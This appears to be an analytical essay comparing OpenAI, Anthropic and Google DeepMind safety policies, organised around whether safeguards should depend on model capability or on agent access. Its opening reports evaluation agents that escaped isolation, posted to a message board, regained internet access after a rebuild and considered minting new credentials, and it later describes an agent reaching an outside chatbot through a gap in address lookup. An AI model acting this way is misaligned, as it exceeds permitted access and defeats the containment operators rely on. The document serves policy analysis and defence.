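OpenAI already had a version of such a rule. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), OpenAI's monitoring had focused on types of work that could combine advanced capabilities with tools, sensitive systems and network access. But it didn't cover every task that used tools and wasn't running on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

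The agents were supposed to be isolated, so a rule based on their intended access would have classed them as low-risk. But their actual authority included everything they could reach through flaws OpenAI didn't know about, so nobody could have listed it in advance. A more practical rule would apply when there are signs that an agent has more access than intended, such as an isolated agent connecting to the internet. An OpenAI team had noticed a message board and unauthorised internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in July didn't know how significant these findings were.

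After the break-in, OpenAI paused frontier models in its research clusters on any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. The pause covered agents that might gain more access, as well as those already known to have it.

The incident also shows the danger of relaxing rules as soon as an agent loses access. In early July, before the attack, OpenAI removed exposed credentials, rebuilt the system that agents had been using as a message board, and then resumed the evaluations. By 8 July, agents had set up a new board and were back on the internet. A rule based only on current access would have relaxed after the rebuild, even though the agents' recent behaviour was good reason to keep it strict. When an operator removes access because of misuse, the stricter rules should stay until someone has found out how the agents got that access and whether they could get it again.

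Some agents didn't treat losing access as a reason to stop. METR reports that when their credentials stopped working, one agent considered creating a new token, and another guessed that the service was overloaded and decided to wait. An operator that withdraws access should therefore cancel the credential and also tell the agent why and what it must stop doing.

Stricter duties alone probably wouldn't have prevented the attack, because many agents knew they were exceeding their task and continued anyway. OpenAI is now training models to stay within their original task and permissions even when they discover new tools or credentials. But a duty to report unexpected access can work only if the agent has somewhere to send the report, and these agents had no obvious way to report a problem. METR found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it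 tried. One of these agents recognised a serious security breach and considered notifying someone, but noted that there was no user to tell.

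## How AI developers tie safeguards to capability and access

The monitoring that missed OpenAI's agents in July was part of a larger system for deciding how much protection a model needs. Several AI developers publish policies of this kind, based mainly on what a model can do. Access has only recently begun to play a larger part in them.

### Thresholds and safeguards

Under most of these policies, the developer decides in advance which abilities would be dangerous and what safeguards each one requires. It then tests its models, and if one crosses a threshold, the developer must apply the matching safeguards. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* describes the same approach and adds that developers should be ready to pause if the safeguards aren't in place. Deciding in advance matters because a company with a finished and profitable model has a strong motive to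 conclude that it is safe enough.

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automate the search for useful flaws and ways to exploit them. It is Critical if, with tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal.

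A model that reaches High capability needs security controls during development and safeguards before OpenAI deploys it. For cybersecurity, external release requires safeguards against misuse by customers, while large-scale use inside the company requires safeguards against the model itself acting contrary to its developers' intentions. A Critical model needs safeguards during development too, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In 2025 OpenAI hadn't yet worked out which safeguards would be good enough for a Critical model, so its rule was to halt further development until it had.

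OpenAI's framework is meant for severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The loss of PocketOS's database was far below that threshold, and a stricter reading of the framework wouldn't have prevented it.

### Capability tests already assume access

OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks refers to a "tool-augmented model". One of its Critical thresholds for biology covers a model that could make a biological threat without human intervention if people connected it to laboratory equipment. These thresholds therefore depend on what a model could do with suitable tools, whatever tools a particular user gives it.

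OpenAI applied this test in 2026, when it designated Astra its first Critical model in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September. It said that "with the right tools and access", Astra could find unknown flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out attacks on them without anyone directing each step. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that in expert-led tests, Astra had found such flaws in a web browser and in the core of an operating system and built working attacks on them.

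Under this approach, Astra is a Critical model even when someone uses it only to correct spelling. Gaining a tool mid-task doesn't change its classification, because the tests already assumed it might have one.

The weak point in tying safeguards to capability is the assumption that tests find everything a model can do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists an intention to test models in ways that don't underestimate them as one of the features these policies share. That is difficult because a better harness may draw out abilities that the test missed. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations, treats a one-time test result as a lower bound on what a model can do. A model could therefore cross a capability threshold after release without retraining, if users learn to get more out of it.

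To test a model with worst-case access, a developer has to grant it that access temporarily. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the agents that broke into Hugging Face were running with reduced safeguards so that OpenAI could measure the full cyber risk. A capability test can be among the most dangerous tasks a model performs, so it needs its own precautions before anyone knows the result.

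### Monitoring that depends on tools

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced stricter rules in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It made monitoring compulsory for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and had also monitored all use of Astra with tools since 7 August (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

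The second rule depends on both capability and access. Astra was on the list because of its abilities, but the monitoring applied when it had tools. This is sensible, since a model that can only produce text can't break into a server by itself.

The monitoring uses classifiers that examine the model's internal activity at every token, a small piece of text that the model reads or writes. OpenAI aims for an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious behaviour. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that the system adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, and that OpenAI won't pass this cost on to customers.

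When monitoring adds 20% to the cost of a run, it matters which runs a company monitors. In a hypothetical company where runs with tools use a tenth of the computing power, monitoring only those runs would add 2% to the total computing bill, while monitoring everything would add 20%. This selective monitoring works only if the company knows which runs have tools and how capable the models are. In July OpenAI misjudged a model's capability. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company hadn't monitored the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do.

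Half an hour would also have been far too long at PocketOS. This kind of monitoring can stop a long attack like the one on Hugging Face, but an agent with a dangerous credential needs limits that take effect before it can do damage.

### Three stages of access

On 18 November OpenAI described a broader arrangement in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model passes through three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. Each stage relies on a different mix of safeguards, and a model needs a safety review before it moves to the next. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 gives a detailed account in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

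In the research stage, OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't yet trust the model's training to prevent harm. It trains its most advanced models without internet access, behind three layers of separation. It also has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out, so that staff can find the gaps. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the system alerts the security team and stops the work automatically.

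Such detection has already been useful. On 20 September an agent working on a search task sent a question to an outside chatbot by exploiting a gap in the system that looks up internet addresses. Monitoring caught this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but stopping the work took two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It has since built a control system that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, but this will help only if someone gives the order quickly. In September most of the delay came after a person had started investigating, so the automatic stop is probably the more valuable change.

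In internal deployment, employees use the model for real work, and it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI regards this as a major change in risk. Before a model leaves isolation, the company tests its behaviour and how easy it is to monitor. Afterwards, the company watches for behaviour such as sending confidential data to an unapproved destination. Employees who use Codex must generally also use Auto-review, the second agent that judges risky actions.

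External deployment brings far more users, some of whom want to cause harm. OpenAI runs further tests before release and looks for abuse across many accounts afterwards. It also offers some of its strongest cyber and biology capabilities only to vetted users, so the safeguards in those programmes depend partly on who the user is.

The safeguards change when a model moves to internal deployment because it can now reach Slack and the source code, even if the model is the same. Of OpenAI's policies, this comes closest to a rule that tightens with access, but it applies to a whole company's use of a model. After the model is in internal use, the account of the three stages doesn't include a new safety review each time one employee's agent gains a tool.

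OpenAI is moving the same way with training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September, argues that the company should require structured safety documents before it continues any training run that uses reinforcement learning on a frontier model. OpenAI is still working on a framework for this. It is also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, although the posts on its *Safety* page from 7 October to 9 November don't include a new version.

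### Anthropic's change of approach

Anthropic's policy used to follow the if-then form closely. Version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The policy grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels, and a model that crossed a capability threshold required the safeguards of the next level up.

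The thresholds became harder to apply as models improved. One was whether a model could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed it, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and depended on more subjective judgements than the company would like. Given that uncertainty, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway.

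Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced most of the fixed levels with two kinds of publication. A Risk Report sets out the dangers of Anthropic's models, the protections in place and why the company thinks it should go ahead. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public safety goals, which Anthropic says are not hard commitments. The company kept its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons.

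Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July. Under the heading "Capability or usage threshold", its main table includes a row that depends explicitly on access. This row covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate capacity to pursue goals and deceive. The fear is that such a system could carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects this to matter first inside AI companies, where a model might be able to tamper with the training of its successors.

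The row requires only moderate capability because much of the danger comes from the access. It could apply to a model that helps run Anthropic's training systems, but not to the same model when it formats a customer's spreadsheet.

Crossing this threshold has less strict consequences. Anthropic plans to describe its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk in its Risk Reports. It lists restricting what models can reach, separating systems from each other and reviewing code in a different column, as likely parts of the standard every developer should meet. Anthropic expects to meet that standard but doesn't guarantee it.

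Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It also promises an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses much greater risks than any it has already analysed. The wording compares models with each other, so it is unclear whether an old model that gains dangerous new access inside the company would require an extra analysis or could wait for the next report.

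### Google DeepMind and a comparison

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework keeps the if-then form. It defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could cause severe harm if the company took no precautions. These levels cover misuse, such as cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. The company takes a more exploratory approach to models that might undermine human control. Early-warning tests are meant to alert the company before a model reaches a level.

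Google DeepMind reviews a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before releasing a model that reaches a relevant level. The 2025 version extended this review to large-scale internal use of models at the advanced levels for AI research. As with OpenAI's internal stage, the company's own use of a model can trigger a review even if no customer ever has access to it.

The table compares the three companies, with OpenAI's 2026 practices in a separate row.

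| Policy | What triggers a safeguard | What it attaches to | When the company reassesses | If one deployed agent gains a tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Capability reaches High or Critical | The model, with some safeguards specific to internal or external use | During development and before deployment | Nothing changes |
| OpenAI, 2026 monitoring and stages | Capability, use of tools, or a move to a new stage | The workload and the stage, and in some programmes the user | Before each new stage, with monitoring in between | No new review, but checks may catch a risky action |
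| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 | Capability, or heavy reliance combined with access to sensitive assets | The model or a class of systems, with exemptions from some filters for trusted users | Every three to six months, and sooner for much riskier models | Nothing changes automatically |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 | Capability reaches a critical level | The model, and at some levels its large-scale internal use | Regular early-warning tests and a review before release | Nothing changes automatically |

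Suppose the GitHub assistant runs on one of these companies' models, and its user approves a write token halfway through a task. The assistant can now change the code that customers run, but none of the policies requires the developer to reassess the assistant. The filters that came with the model work as before. If the harness prompts the user to approve the first push, that prompt comes from the product's permission system, not the company's policy on catastrophic risk.

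OpenAI's August rule is a partial exception. It would have made monitoring compulsory when Astra gained its first tool, but further tools would have made no difference, however powerful they were. By November OpenAI was monitoring its frontier models in most uses inside and outside the company, so even the first tool now matters less. This broad monitoring is simpler and safer than relying on a trigger, but it treats a tool that reads a calendar much like one that deletes servers.

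When a model in the research stage gains unapproved access to the internet, the system stops the work without waiting for a review. This is the strongest response to a change in access. An operator could treat deployed agents the same way, for example by suspending the GitHub assistant if it starts using a token that the operator never issued.

### The case for judging by model

A developer doesn't control what its customers connect to a model. One user may give it a read-only token, while another leaves an administrator's key in a file. OpenAI can't see either credential until the agent uses it, and may not see it even then. If the company based its safeguards on the access it had been told about, one careless user could leave a dangerous model lightly protected, so it is safer to assume worst-case access.

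Judging by model also keeps the number of decisions small. A company that releases ten models a year can spend weeks on each. If its customers connected a million tools a day, even a one-minute human review of each connection would take about 2,000 people working eight-hour days. Software could do most of the reviews, but somebody would still have to write the rules and deal with the mistakes.

Responsibility is also clearer. Under OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees them. If Astra is released with inadequate safeguards, it is fairly easy to find out who approved the release. But when an agent gains six permissions from four companies during a task, each company can say that the permission it gave was harmless.

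Some dangers don't depend on the agent's access. A model can do harm just by explaining how to make a biological weapon, even if it has no tools. And anyone who steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can connect the model to anything, so protection against theft has to increase with the model's capability.

### The case for judging by access

The argument from worst-case access is weaker than it seems, because the worst case is very rare. Most of Astra's users will never give it what it would need to attack a power grid. If a safeguard costs little, a company can apply it to everyone. If it adds 20% to the cost, blocks legitimate work or makes users wait for approval, applying it everywhere is wasteful, and people will look for ways around it. The company therefore has a reason to concentrate its more burdensome safeguards on agents with greater access, where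 they do the most good.

Capability thresholds also don't cover weaker models, such as the small one with an administrator's key that could delete the wrong database. OpenAI's legal framework sets the bar for serious harm at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. That is lower than the Preparedness Framework's bar, but it still excludes nearly every accident with an ordinary agent. Those accidents depend far more on the agent's access than on whether its model is at the frontier.

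A capability threshold that triggers costly safeguards or a pause also gives the company a reason not to find that its model has crossed it. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that this was one of Anthropic's arguments for changing its policy. Access is easier to establish than capability, because a company can check whether an agent's token can write to a repository without deciding how capable the model is.

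Companies don't always know what an agent can access, as PocketOS and OpenAI both found. A policy that used both capability and access might help, because one trigger could catch what the other missed. If a company underestimated each in one case in 20, and the mistakes were independent, it would underestimate both in only one case in 400.

Mistakes about capability and access aren't independent, though. At Hugging Face, OpenAI underestimated what its model could do, and the model's unexpected skill gave it unexpected access. The two errors are most likely to occur together with the strongest models, where they matter most. Developers should monitor agents built on those models even when their access seems harmless, because they might get past their limits. With weaker models and ordinary users, the access the operator knows about is a much better guide to which safeguards are needed.

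The two approaches also suit different people. The developer knows the most about the model and can set a minimum level of protection that applies wherever it runs. The operator knows, or can find out, which repositories and accounts an agent can reach. The developer can build products that detect a new credential and adjust their checks, but these products can't replace an operator who understands what the credential protects.

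More computing power falls between capability and access. OpenAI cites large research set-ups as one reason for its stricter controls during research, and mentions 10,000 agents that worked together on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. A test of a single agent may not reveal what 10,000 can do together. None of the policies sets a number of agents, or an amount of computing power for a deployed agent, above which the developer must retest. That seems like a gap, since both would be easy to measure without inspecting customers' credentials.

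### How binding are these policies?

The companies wrote these policies themselves and can change them. The clearest case is version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which dropped the company's promise to hold back models it couldn't make safe. Anthropic argued that if it stopped while less careful companies carried on, those companies would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It says it can still pause whenever it thinks it should.

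Anthropic's old promise was weaker than it looked. Williams and Freund point out that a footnote let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. In the personal post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one of the people behind the new version acknowledges that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding [itself] to the mast".

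Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They think it's better for a company to be honest about its limits than to leave in place a promise it wouldn't follow, and they value the new reports. They still worry that a published admission of high risk won't provoke the reaction that a broken promise would. They also object that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress. Version 3.4 requires an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers an extremely capable model and leaves out important information, or if the trust that helps oversee Anthropic asks for one.

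Anthropic publishes some of its failures. In 2024 it reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left some basic techniques out of others. These lapses were small, but in response the company did, among other things, extend the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that rushed tests were worse. That may well be right, but the change also shows how easily a company can respond to a missed deadline by giving itself more time.

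Astra was a harder test of OpenAI's policy. If a model was Critical, the 2025 rule required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified good enough safeguards. When OpenAI couldn't rule out that Astra was Critical, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and put its largest planned training run on hold. These were real sacrifices, and Anthropic said at the time that it saw no need to slow down. But OpenAI kept smaller training jobs and tests running, and it was rewriting the framework at the same time. Whether it kept to the rule depends on what "further development" covers, which OpenAI itself decides.

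Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, recounts a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI denies this and says the team remains.

The law has begun to require some of this. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to meet requirements in California and the European Union, and it must document why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable. It also commits to recording foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might no longer hold. A company could include new kinds of access among those conditions, such as a model gaining control of the systems that train its successor. The company would then have to reconsider its decision when the access changed, even if the model hadn't.

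Even a strictly binding policy would cover only what the developer does. Railway issued the token, and PocketOS lost track of it and left it where an agent could find it. Neither company had signed up to Anthropic's policy, although the agent ran on Anthropic's model.
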